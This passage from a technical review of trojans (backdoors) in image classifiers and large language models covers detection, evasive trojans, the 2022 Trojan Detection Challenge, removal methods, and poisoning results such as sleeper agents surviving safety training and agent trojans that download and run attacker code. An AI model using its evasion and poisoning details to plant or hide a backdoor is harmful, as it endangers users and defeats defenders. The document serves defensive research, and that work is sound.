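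A guarantee for a finished network has to limit what the trigger can change instead. For example, it might rule out any change in the network's answer to a particular image when each pixel shifts by at most 8 brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. This would cover some faint triggers but not a yellow sticker, which changes pixels by far more. A guarantee against small patches would cover the sticker but not a blend that changes the whole image. Neither guarantee would show that the trojan had been removed from the weights.

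TrojAI's final report, from January 2026, is similarly cautious about removal in general. Reese and colleagues list complete removal as unsolved and say the methods they studied can reduce the threat but can't make a defender certain that a repaired network is clean. They advise organisations to also check where their data and models come from, filter inputs while the system is running, and watch for unusual behaviour.

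## Does escaping model-level detection make a trojan easier or harder to remove?

In most removal experiments so far, the attacker had not tried to hide the trojan from someone inspecting the finished network. A supplier who controls the training can hide it by planting an evasive trojan, and the training that makes it evasive might also make it easier or harder to remove. The few direct tests suggest that the effect depends on the removal method. Evasion can make removal guided by a reconstructed trigger fail almost completely, while blind methods are about as effective against evasive trojans as against comparable ordinary ones.

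### How detectors inspect a finished network

Meta neural trojan detection (MNTD), a method by Xu and colleagues, checks a network for trojans using its outputs on a few tuned queries.

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), from 2019, sets a single neuron's activation to a range of values while clean images pass through the network, and checks whether some values push all the images towards the same label. If so, it searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron and tests whether that pattern works as a trigger. ABS is therefore best suited to trojans that depend on a few neurons with an unusually strong effect on one label.

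These methods, like Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches, look for a difference between trojaned and clean networks. An attacker can try to remove that difference through evasive training, which aims to make the network give the target label when the trigger is present and otherwise resemble a clean network in whatever a detector might measure. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) points out that leading detectors based on a network's outputs rely on the attacker not knowing about them. The paper instead analyses a contest in which the attacker retrains the network and the defender retrains the detector.

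### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition between attackers and defenders. In one track, each team submitted 200 trojaned networks that read handwritten digits. The organisers specified the triggers and target labels, and every trigger had to work more than 97% of the time. The page for this track, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), defines the best submissions as those hardest to detect.

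The organisers ran three detectors on each submission and recorded the highest AUROC. It was 94.1% for ordinary trojans and 73.9% for the organisers' own evasive trojans. For the three best teams' submissions, it was 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%, about the same as guessing.

The organisers trained one detector, MNTD, on some of each team's networks and tested it on the rest, but it did no better than chance against the winners. The other two detectors used fixed scores, and the rules accidentally encouraged teams to push the detectors' performance below 50%, so reversing the scores would have detected trojans better than chance. Even after allowing for this, the winning trojans evaded detection better than the organisers' own.

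In other tracks, teams tried to detect or analyse evasive trojans. The table compares the best team's results with those of the best existing method the organisers tried. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover.

| Task | Best existing method | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the organisers' trojans | 73.7% AUROC | 99.98% AUROC |
| Name the target label | 55.7% accuracy | 98.6% accuracy |
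| Locate the patch | 6.6% overlap | 28.4% overlap |
| Detect a rival team's trojans (final round) | 60.3% AUROC | 100% AUROC |

The trojans in the final round came from the team that placed second in the evasive track. MNTD scored 49.8% on them and ABS 49.0%, but two teams separated them perfectly from clean networks. The winners of the two detection rounds built detectors that analyzed the weights directly. One team calculated summary statistics for each layer and trained a small model on them, which worked well on the digit and CIFAR networks. Mazeika and colleagues suggest it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

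A customer with one downloaded network probably couldn't match these scores. The detection track gave teams a labelled collection of clean and trojaned networks to learn from, and many of the networks were small. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best under those conditions and becomes much less effective on large, complex networks.

None of the challenge's five tracks involved removing a trojan, so its results can suggest why removal might be easier or harder, but they can't show which it is.

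### Why an evasive trojan might be easier to remove

Mazeika and colleagues made evasive trojans by fine-tuning clean networks while keeping them similar to other clean networks, so an evasive trojan may be only a small change to a clean network's weights. If it is, a small change in the opposite direction would remove it.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) describes a dilemma for an attacker who edits a network's weights. If the changes are small, a defender can remove the trojan by fine-tuning the network or adding random noise to its weights, but a defender can recognise large changes as anomalies.

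However, an evasive network doesn't necessarily have weights close to a clean network's. Two networks can give similar outputs with very different weights, and in the challenge, trojans that MNTD couldn't find from the outputs were easy to find from the weights. Even if a clean network is nearby, the defender doesn't know which direction it is in. Fine-tuning may not reach it, because it barely changes a network that already does well on clean images.

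The trigger may also be more delicate. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a trigger before it stopped working, which they call its effective radius. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse was generally better at detecting trojans with a larger radius. Differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in Neural Cleanse's AUROC.

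Trigger inversion starts with an arbitrary pattern and improves it step by step, so it can get close to the real trigger more easily when many similar patterns also work. If only near-exact copies work, the search can skip past the trigger or settle on a different pattern.

### Trigger robustness and task distance

A theorem in the TrojAI final report suggests that a trigger which tolerates more variation should be easier to detect by other methods too. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, proved the original version. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The clean task consists of ordinary images with the right labels, while the trojaned task also contains triggered images with the target label. The distance between them is

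d = largest possible value of [average of h over one task − average of h over the other]

where h can be any function that gives each pair a score from 0 to 1. We can think of h as the best possible test for telling which task a pair came from. If the tasks are identical, d is 0, and if they have nothing in common, d is 1.

The theorem puts limits on this distance:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

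- **Pr(B)** is the probability that an ordinary input belongs to B, the set of inputs on which the trigger works.
- **κ** (kappa) is Pr(B) divided by the probability of seeing the triggered versions of those inputs in ordinary use. It is large if images like the triggered ones hardly ever occur naturally.
- **β** (beta) sets how heavily triggered inputs count in the trojaned task. Tang and colleagues treat β/(1 + β) as the poisoning rate.
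- **Δ** (delta) measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two tasks differ on triggered inputs, mainly in the labels they give them.
- **Z** rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It equals 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β · Pr(B).

The theorem applies when κβ is at least 1, which means triggered inputs carry at least as much weight in the trojaned task as they would in ordinary use.

Suppose β is 0.1, κ is 400 and Δ is 1. If the trigger works on nine of ten equally common classes, Pr(B) is 0.9 and the distance is about 0.083. If it works on only one class, Pr(B) is 0.1 and the distance falls to about 0.010. A source-specific trojan therefore changes the task much less than one that works on nearly every class.

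Reese and colleagues use Pr(B) to connect distance with trigger robustness. If slight variations of the trigger also work, more inputs can activate the trojan, so Pr(B) rises, which normally raises both limits on the distance. Tang and colleagues tested six detection methods on four datasets and found that trojans with a greater task distance were easier to detect.

The theorem also shows why making a trigger fainter may not hide it from a detector. When κ is large, the term containing Δ almost disappears and the distance stays close to its upper limit, so an attacker has to reduce κ and Δ together. Tang and colleagues estimated that κ was about 400 for a small patch but only about 55 for another trigger, even though the second changed the pixels slightly more. Their own attack, designed to reduce both quantities, had a distance less than 40% of the patch's and nearly the same success rate.

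The theorem supports the claim that evasive triggers tend to tolerate less variation. But it compares tasks and has no term for the weights or for a repair, so the claim that such triggers are easier to remove is an inference from the idea that a delicate trigger should be easy to disturb.

Tests by Zhu and colleagues give that idea little support. Their method, GRASP, reduces a trigger's effective radius by teaching the network to ignore imperfect copies. They damaged triggered images with ordinary edits such as changing the brightness or compressing the file. At the strongest brightness setting, an ordinary patch worked on 74.6% of images and the GRASP version on 69.2%. At the strongest compression setting, the GRASP version did slightly better, at 42.5% against 39.2%. It also did better when they reduced the contrast.

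If an attacker made the radius so small that the trigger tolerated less noise than the network's ordinary task, a defender could add enough noise to every input to break the trigger without changing the network's correct answers. Zhu and colleagues found that a patch trigger normally tolerates much more noise than the ordinary task, so an attacker can reduce the radius a lot before this happens.

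### Why an evasive trojan might be harder to remove

Guided removal depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment on text models, training with reconstructed triggers reduced attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%.

The challenge showed that evasion can make the trigger and its target label hard to find. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label for just over half of the networks and almost never found the patch's location. The best team identified nearly all the labels, but its overlap score was only 28.4%. If the predicted and true patches were the same size, that score would mean the prediction covered about 44% of the true patch.

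A method that needs the target label but not the trigger's appearance might do better. For example, the repair by Iwahana and colleagues uses clean images and a target label to calculate a change to the activations. It might work on an evasive trojan once a better detector has identified the label, but this is an inference that the challenge didn't test.

Better search methods can also recover some of the lost information. Reese and colleagues describe triggers in object-detection networks that work only if the patch has a specific pattern, and general trigger-inversion methods often missed them. ODSCAN, which searches only for polygon-shaped patches, reached an average detection accuracy of 94% on 594 networks, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

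Pruning may also be harder, because if ABS finds no neuron with an unusual influence on one label, the trojan may be spread over many neurons that the network also needs for its normal task. However, fine-pruning looks for neurons that are barely active on clean images, not for those with an unusual influence on one label, so a network that evades ABS could still be easy to prune. The strongest evidence that this kind of hiding can hinder removal is that Grond, the attack that limits how much a trojan stands out in the weights, survived most of the repairs tested on it.

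Evasion also matters for a simpler reason. If a defender repairs only the networks that a detector flags, then

chance of removing a trojan = chance of detecting it × chance that the repair works

Suppose a repair works on 95% of trojans, and the defender repairs only the networks that a detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of trojans, the defender removes 85.5% of them. If evasive training lowers the detection rate to 10%, the defender removes only 9.5%, even though the repair works as well as before. Repairing every network avoids this problem but reduces clean accuracy, as described earlier.

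### Removal tests on harder-to-detect trojans

Zhu and colleagues tested guided removal directly by reconstructing triggers with TABOR, a trigger-inversion method similar to Neural Cleanse, and training the network to ignore them. This lowered attack success by 97.5 percentage points for an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.5 points for the same attack with GRASP.

The reconstructed triggers help explain the failure. With GRASP, they overlapped the real ones by less than 20%. They also worked on clean networks almost as often as on the trojaned ones, which suggests that the search found natural trojans instead of the attacker's. Training against those patterns would probably do little to remove the planted trojan.

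GRASP hid the trojan better from some detectors than from others. For the patch on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's AUROC fell from 79.9% to 54.7%. The AUROC of Pixel, another trigger-inversion method, fell from 91.8% to 80.2%, so Pixel could still often tell trojaned networks from clean ones.

The researchers also compared other repairs with and without GRASP. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each repair, first for the ordinary version and then for the GRASP version. DEFEAT uses a faint trigger and also hides in the activations. The adaptive blend is the attack Qi and colleagues designed to overlap with clean data. GangSweep reconstructs triggers with a second network instead of the usual step-by-step search.

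| Removal method | Trojan | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | DEFEAT | 81.4%, 83.2% | 87.6%, 88.0% | 80.3%, 81.9% |
| Attention distillation | DEFEAT | 79.2%, 79.6% | 81.1%, 80.3% | 80.3%, 80.7% |
| GangSweep | Adaptive blend | 64.9%, 65.4% | 59.3%, 63.2% | 62.1%, 63.5% |

GRASP made little difference to any of these methods. GangSweep is also a guided method, so evading one way of reconstructing a trigger doesn't necessarily make other guided repairs worse. But Zhu and colleagues chose each trojan because it already resisted the method being tested. Their results show that GRASP didn't make resistant trojans easier to remove, but not what it would do to a trojan that fine-pruning normally removes.

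Hong and colleagues tested a different kind of hidden trojan, in which the attacker edits a trained network's weights directly, without poisoned examples. These handcrafted trojans worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three points in the main tests.

The attacker evaded Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits mostly by using a larger trigger. A checkerboard of more than 12 by 12 pixels reduced the detection rate to 10% and still worked over 98% of the time. A person would easily see a trigger this large on a 28 by 28 pixel digit image, but Neural Cleanse is designed to find small patches.

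The next table compares the attack success rates of handcrafted trojans and ordinary poisoned ones after two blind repairs. The house numbers come from street photographs.

| Dataset and trigger | Fine-tuning, poisoned | Fine-tuning, handcrafted | Fine-pruning, poisoned | Fine-pruning, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
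| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |
| House numbers, checkerboard | 97% | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| House numbers, random pattern | 97% | 97% | 80% | 89% |

The handcrafted trojans resisted fine-tuning slightly better than the poisoned ones in four of the six cases. Fine-pruning weakened the handcrafted trojans more than the poisoned ones on CIFAR-10, but less on the house numbers. Neither method came close to removing a handcrafted trojan.

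The attack had separate features for surviving repairs, so we can't conclude that evading detection made it harder to remove. To survive fine-tuning, Hong and colleagues kept the neurons that carry the trojan inactive on clean images. Liu and colleagues had said that fine-tuning leaves such neurons unchanged. To survive fine-pruning, Hong and colleagues avoided filters that respond weakly to clean images. Pruning might still remove the inactive neurons, but the fine-pruning test didn't check this, because it covered only the convolutional filters and those neurons were in the network's later layers.

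Another test by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the idea that small changes are easier to undo. Their handcrafted trojans remained more than 98% effective after they added random noise to the weights or limited how large the weights could be. They write that earlier attacks that planted trojans through small, calculated changes to the weights held up less well.

Neither study repaired a network like those in the challenge, which are trained so that the whole network stays similar to clean ones. To isolate the effect of evasion, researchers could plant the same trigger with and without the evasive training and apply the same repairs to both networks. The repairs would need to include ones that usually work, such as FT-SAM, because a method that fails on ordinary trojans can't show whether evasion makes removal harder. The two networks would also need matching attack success rates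 and clean accuracy before the repair.

### Removing a trojan that nobody can detect

Hong and colleagues doubt that any defence can find and remove every possible trojan. They compare a network from an untrusted supplier to a compiled program, in which no automatic tool is guaranteed to find every hidden function. But they say that fine-tuning would always succeed if it continued long enough, because it would amount to training the network from scratch. A defender with enough clean data and computing power can therefore remove a trojan without finding it, although this gives up most of the benefit of having a trained network.

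Theoretical work also separates detection from removal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, showed that a malicious supplier could plant a trojan that no efficient test can detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. In one version, the trigger is a digital signature, so a tester who lacks the supplier's secret key and can only send inputs to the network has no practical way to find one that activates the trojan. For some simple kinds of network, even a tester who can read all the weights provably can't tell the trojaned network from a clean one.

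These results don't apply to every evasive trojan. The ones in the challenge's final round fooled the existing detectors but weren't proven undetectable, and new detectors found them all. Even a provably undetectable trojan might still be removable, because the proof covers only what a tester can learn about the network, not what happens when someone changes it.

In later work, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, from 2024, Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a trojan without detecting it. The approach relies on the structure of the correct answers. In a simplified example, suppose that the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term. For any random input r,

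f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender gives the suspect network x + r and r instead of x, then subtracts its answer for r from its answer for x + r. She repeats this with many random values of r. If r is random enough, neither input is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. As long as the network is right on most random inputs, the most common result will be the correct answer for x.

The defender needs to know that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule, but she doesn't need to know the trigger, the target label or whether the network has a trojan at all. The paper's proofs cover cases such as linear and polynomial functions, and nobody has a comparably simple rule for whether a photograph shows a stop sign. Adding a random image to the photograph may produce an image that the network can't recognise, and subtracting the answers won't recover the right label.

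## Do these defences work on large language models?

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, its developers train it further on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can insert a trojan at either stage.

Activation clustering found the signature in poisoned film reviews, but that network had only two labels. A language model can produce any text, so a defender can't sort its training data into a few classes and split each one in two, or test each possible target label in turn as with a ten-label classifier. The training data is also far too large to read.

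A rare string of characters is the text equivalent of a yellow sticker, and most readers would notice it. But a trigger can also be a topic, a writing style, a sentence structure or a combination of ordinary phrases, in which case there may be no single suspicious word to find.

### How much poison does it take?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which implied that larger models should be harder to attack because they train on more text.

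They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the other half, all from the two smallest sizes, on about 10 or 40. To each training set they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

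The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the attack success rate also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

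The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them, and one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

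### Why cluster size doesn't help

The relative-size test treats a cluster as poison if it contains an unusually small share of its class. Without labels, the defender would have to treat all the text as one class. K-means would probably split it by a large natural difference, such as that between code and prose, and the poison would be mixed in with clean text in one of the clusters.

More clusters wouldn't solve this. With 1,000 clusters, each would hold 155,000 documents on average, so a cluster containing all the poison would still be 99.8% clean. Clusters of about 250 documents could isolate the poison, but there would be 620,000 of them, and nearly all would be small for reasons unrelated to poisoning. For example, one might contain recipes from the same website.

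Spectral signatures, the method that scores each example by its distance from the average, has a similar problem. The rarer the poison is, the further apart the poisoned and clean averages have to be for the method's guarantee to hold. They have to be about 8 standard deviations apart when the poisoned share is 9%, and more than 1,900 when it is 0.00016%. The method might still work when poison is this rare, but its guarantee is no use.

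A filter also has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents, since an attacker can plant extra ones in case some are caught. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to remove 96% of them to leave only 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the gibberish experiment. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about filters in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

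### Filtering fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and methods that use the model's internals work better on them. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. Each poisoned answer included an invitation to click a malicious link.

One of the methods, CUBE, clusters the examples by their activations, much as activation clustering does. Another, GraCeFul, clusters them by their gradients, which show how training on each example would change the model's weights.

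GradSentry, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, uses gradients without clustering. It finds the 16 main directions in an example's gradient and calculates the share p of the total that each direction accounts for. The score is

score = −(sum of p · log p) / log 16

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model has to learn both the normal answer and the link between the trigger and the attacker's text. The length of the poisoned answers may also raise their scores. The attacker's extra sentence made them longer, and the gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a very short answer's gradient can't spread over many directions.

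GradSentry caught every poisoned example for all four triggers on all four datasets. CUBE caught at least 98%, but in one test about four in five of the examples it flagged were clean. When models were fine-tuned on the data left after filtering by any of the three methods, the trojans worked on at most 0.3% of triggered inputs. The idea behind activation clustering therefore also works on fine-tuning data, though with many false alarms.

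The same experiments included ONION, a 2021 method that deletes words from the input if they make the text less predictable. We would therefore expect its success to depend on how conspicuous the trigger is. The table shows the attack success rate with ONION on each dataset.

| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd inserted words | 5.9% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Added sentence | 1.1% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
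| Words in several parts of the input | 1.5% | 17.6% | 93.0% | 53.0% |
| Biblical style | 92.6% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

The style trigger survived best on every dataset, although sometimes only slightly. Filters that examined the model's internals caught it about as well as they caught the inserted words. As with image classifiers, a conspicuous trigger is easier to find by examining the input, but not necessarily by examining the network.

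Poisoned examples can be even harder to detect when the trigger is a topic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the topic. The test didn't include methods that use activations or gradients.

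Some filters still need labels. *SCOUT* (2025) measures how strongly each word pushes a temporary classifier towards a target class, so it suits tasks such as sorting reviews better than open-ended writing. It increased fine-tuning time by 19% to 32%.

None of these results shows that a filter could clean the data used to train a model from scratch. The lowest poisoned share in the GradSentry tests was 1%, about 6,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. It is not known whether the filter would still catch nearly all the poison at that lower share. Computing time may be a smaller obstacle. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one machine would take 36 to 90 days to score 155 million documents, or longer if the documents were long. A developer could also tolerate losing 1% of the clean text to false alarms.

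### Trojans that survive post-training

Post-training is a kind of fine-tuning on clean data, so it might remove a trojan by accident. The best-known early test was *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned trojans into language models and then gave the models ordinary safety training. The trojans survived, and were more likely to survive in larger models. But the researchers had planted them after the models' initial training, so the result didn't show whether a trojan learned from web text would also survive.

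Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan. They didn't test this for their gibberish trojan, which was part of a separate experiment.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then turned the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The poison planted a trojan that, when triggered, made the agent download and run the attacker's code. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

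In the largest model, the file-path trojan worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the agent learned from example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After all three stages, the rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so they are much higher than the chance per attempt. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, about 28% of prompts would count as successes.

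The file-path trojan became more effective as models got larger, working on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one. It worked just as well with file paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned data. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without a trigger.

Here the more ordinary-looking trigger, a file path, was stronger than the rare string. Its ordinary appearance may not be the reason, because the two triggers also reached the agent differently. The file path was part of the user's own request, while the rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

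Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the trojan worked on 1.4% of prompts. Planting the gibberish trojan took slightly less text, so a small, fixed number of documents may not be enough for a more complicated behaviour that also has to survive post-training.

### Removing the trojan without knowing the trigger

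In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) removed one trojan by planting and then removing another. They first measured the average change in activations that each trigger causes. When trojans had the same aim, such as making the model answer harmful requests, these changes were similar even if the triggers were not. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds of trigger, where 1 means the changes have the same direction.

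Their method fine-tunes the suspect model to answer harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender has chosen, then trains it to refuse those same requests. Because the two trojans involve similar changes inside the model, removing the defender's should also weaken the attacker's.

The table shows how often a model with eight billion weights answered harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger. CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for internal changes that cause harmful answers and trains the model to resist them. I-BAU does something similar for images.

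| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR's 8.1% for the random string came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. As with image classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning was unreliable. Pruning also did badly, but this version deleted the smallest weights added by fine-tuning, so we can't infer how well fine-pruning, which searches for quiet neurons, would do.

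Again, a trigger's visibility did not predict how hard the trojan was to remove. The style trigger, which is hard to spot, was the hardest for every method to remove. But ordinary fine-tuning removed the sentence-structure trojan, which is also hard to spot, more successfully than the trojan with a conspicuous random string. The test used only 99 harmful requests per trigger, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

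The dummy method's main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy trojan with a different aim, it didn't reliably remove the attacker's. A defender could plant several, but this would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

### Removing the trojan when the trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can find its effect inside the model and edit the weights directly. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) calculated the average change in activations that a trigger causes, much as Iwahana and colleagues did. The NEEDLE method then edits the weights so that the model's layers can no longer add anything to the activations in the direction of that change.

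The difficulty is that this direction overlaps with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the trojan's direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a layer writes w = (2, 1). The amount of w along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Simply subtracting that part gives

w − 2b = (0.8, −0.6)

This removes the trojan's part but also cuts the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE makes the change only along u, the part of b that doesn't overlap with refusal, which here is (0, 0.8):

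w − 2u / ‖u‖² = (2, −1.5)

The result has nothing left along b, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal part is still 2.

In one test, removing the trojan's direction without protecting refusal increased the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. With NEEDLE, the increase was 5.8 points.

Across six trojans, NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in one four-billion-weight model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in another. It did worst on trojans that made the model refuse harmless requests, with attack success as high as 15.5%, as might be expected of a method designed to preserve refusals. CROW reduced attack success to 5.0% in the first model but lowered that model's capabilities by 14.8%. In the second model, attack success remained at 63.3% after CROW.

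These results are better than Yu's with image classifiers, where erasing the trigger's direction worked for a patch but failed for three other triggers. However, Kim and colleagues tested only an inserted word and a sentence stating the year as triggers, not a style or a topic.

Training on the real trigger with clean answers, one of the most dependable repairs for image classifiers, was less dependable here. It almost completely removed the trojans that made the model insert an insult or refuse a harmless request, but the ones that added a secret key to computer code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. Those trojans worked only when a request contained the trigger and asked for code, and the repair used general requests. The model probably already answered most of those normally, even with the trigger, so the repair had little to correct. Source-specific triggers pose the same problem in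 image classifiers, because the defender needs the right kind of input as well as the trigger.

### Finding the attacker's text instead of the trigger

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and the methods used to search for triggers in images don't transfer directly to text. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word slightly in the same way. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search for influential words also has to exclude words that affect the model's answer without any trojan. For example, "magnificent" will push even a clean model towards calling a review positive.

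BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that if a trojan makes a model write a fixed sentence, the model will often complete that sentence when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token after many ordinary prompts. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the model keeps giving high probability to the same continuation across prompts, BAIT reports that text as the attacker's target.

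*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) says that BAIT's original evaluation covered 153 language models and reported an average AUROC of 98%, compared with about 61% for earlier methods. But BAIT relies on the attacker wanting the model to output a fixed text. It missed a trojan in *bi-GRPO* (2025) that made the model give a different harmful answer to each request. It also missed one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) whose trigger was the length of the input.

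BAIT doesn't repair a model, but a defender could use the text it recovers to work out what the attacker wanted. She needs to know this to choose a dummy trojan, so the two methods might work well together.

Several of BAIT's inventors also worked on TrojAI, which began to study large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The programme had some success in using reconstructed triggers to repair text models, but Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. They were concerned about the huge number of possible inputs and about triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. BAIT's high score doesn't contradict this, because a test on trojans with fixed outputs can't show whether a method could find such triggers.

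### Untested on language models

Many image classifiers relearned a removed trojan after brief training on a few poisoned examples. Kim and colleagues leave testing for relearning to future work, so NEEDLE's low attack success rates don't show that it removes trojans permanently. Relearning matters more for language models, because people often download one and fine-tune it again on their own data.

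The effect of evasive training on removal is also unknown. An attacker who expected the dummy method could try to make the trigger change the activations in an unusual way, and one who expected NEEDLE could spread the trojan over many directions. Neither paper tested its method against an attacker who had prepared for it.

None of these experiments varied only how noticeable a text trigger was. Researchers could do this by rewriting one, three or all of the sentences in each poisoned example in a biblical style, while keeping the model, target behaviour and number of examples the same.
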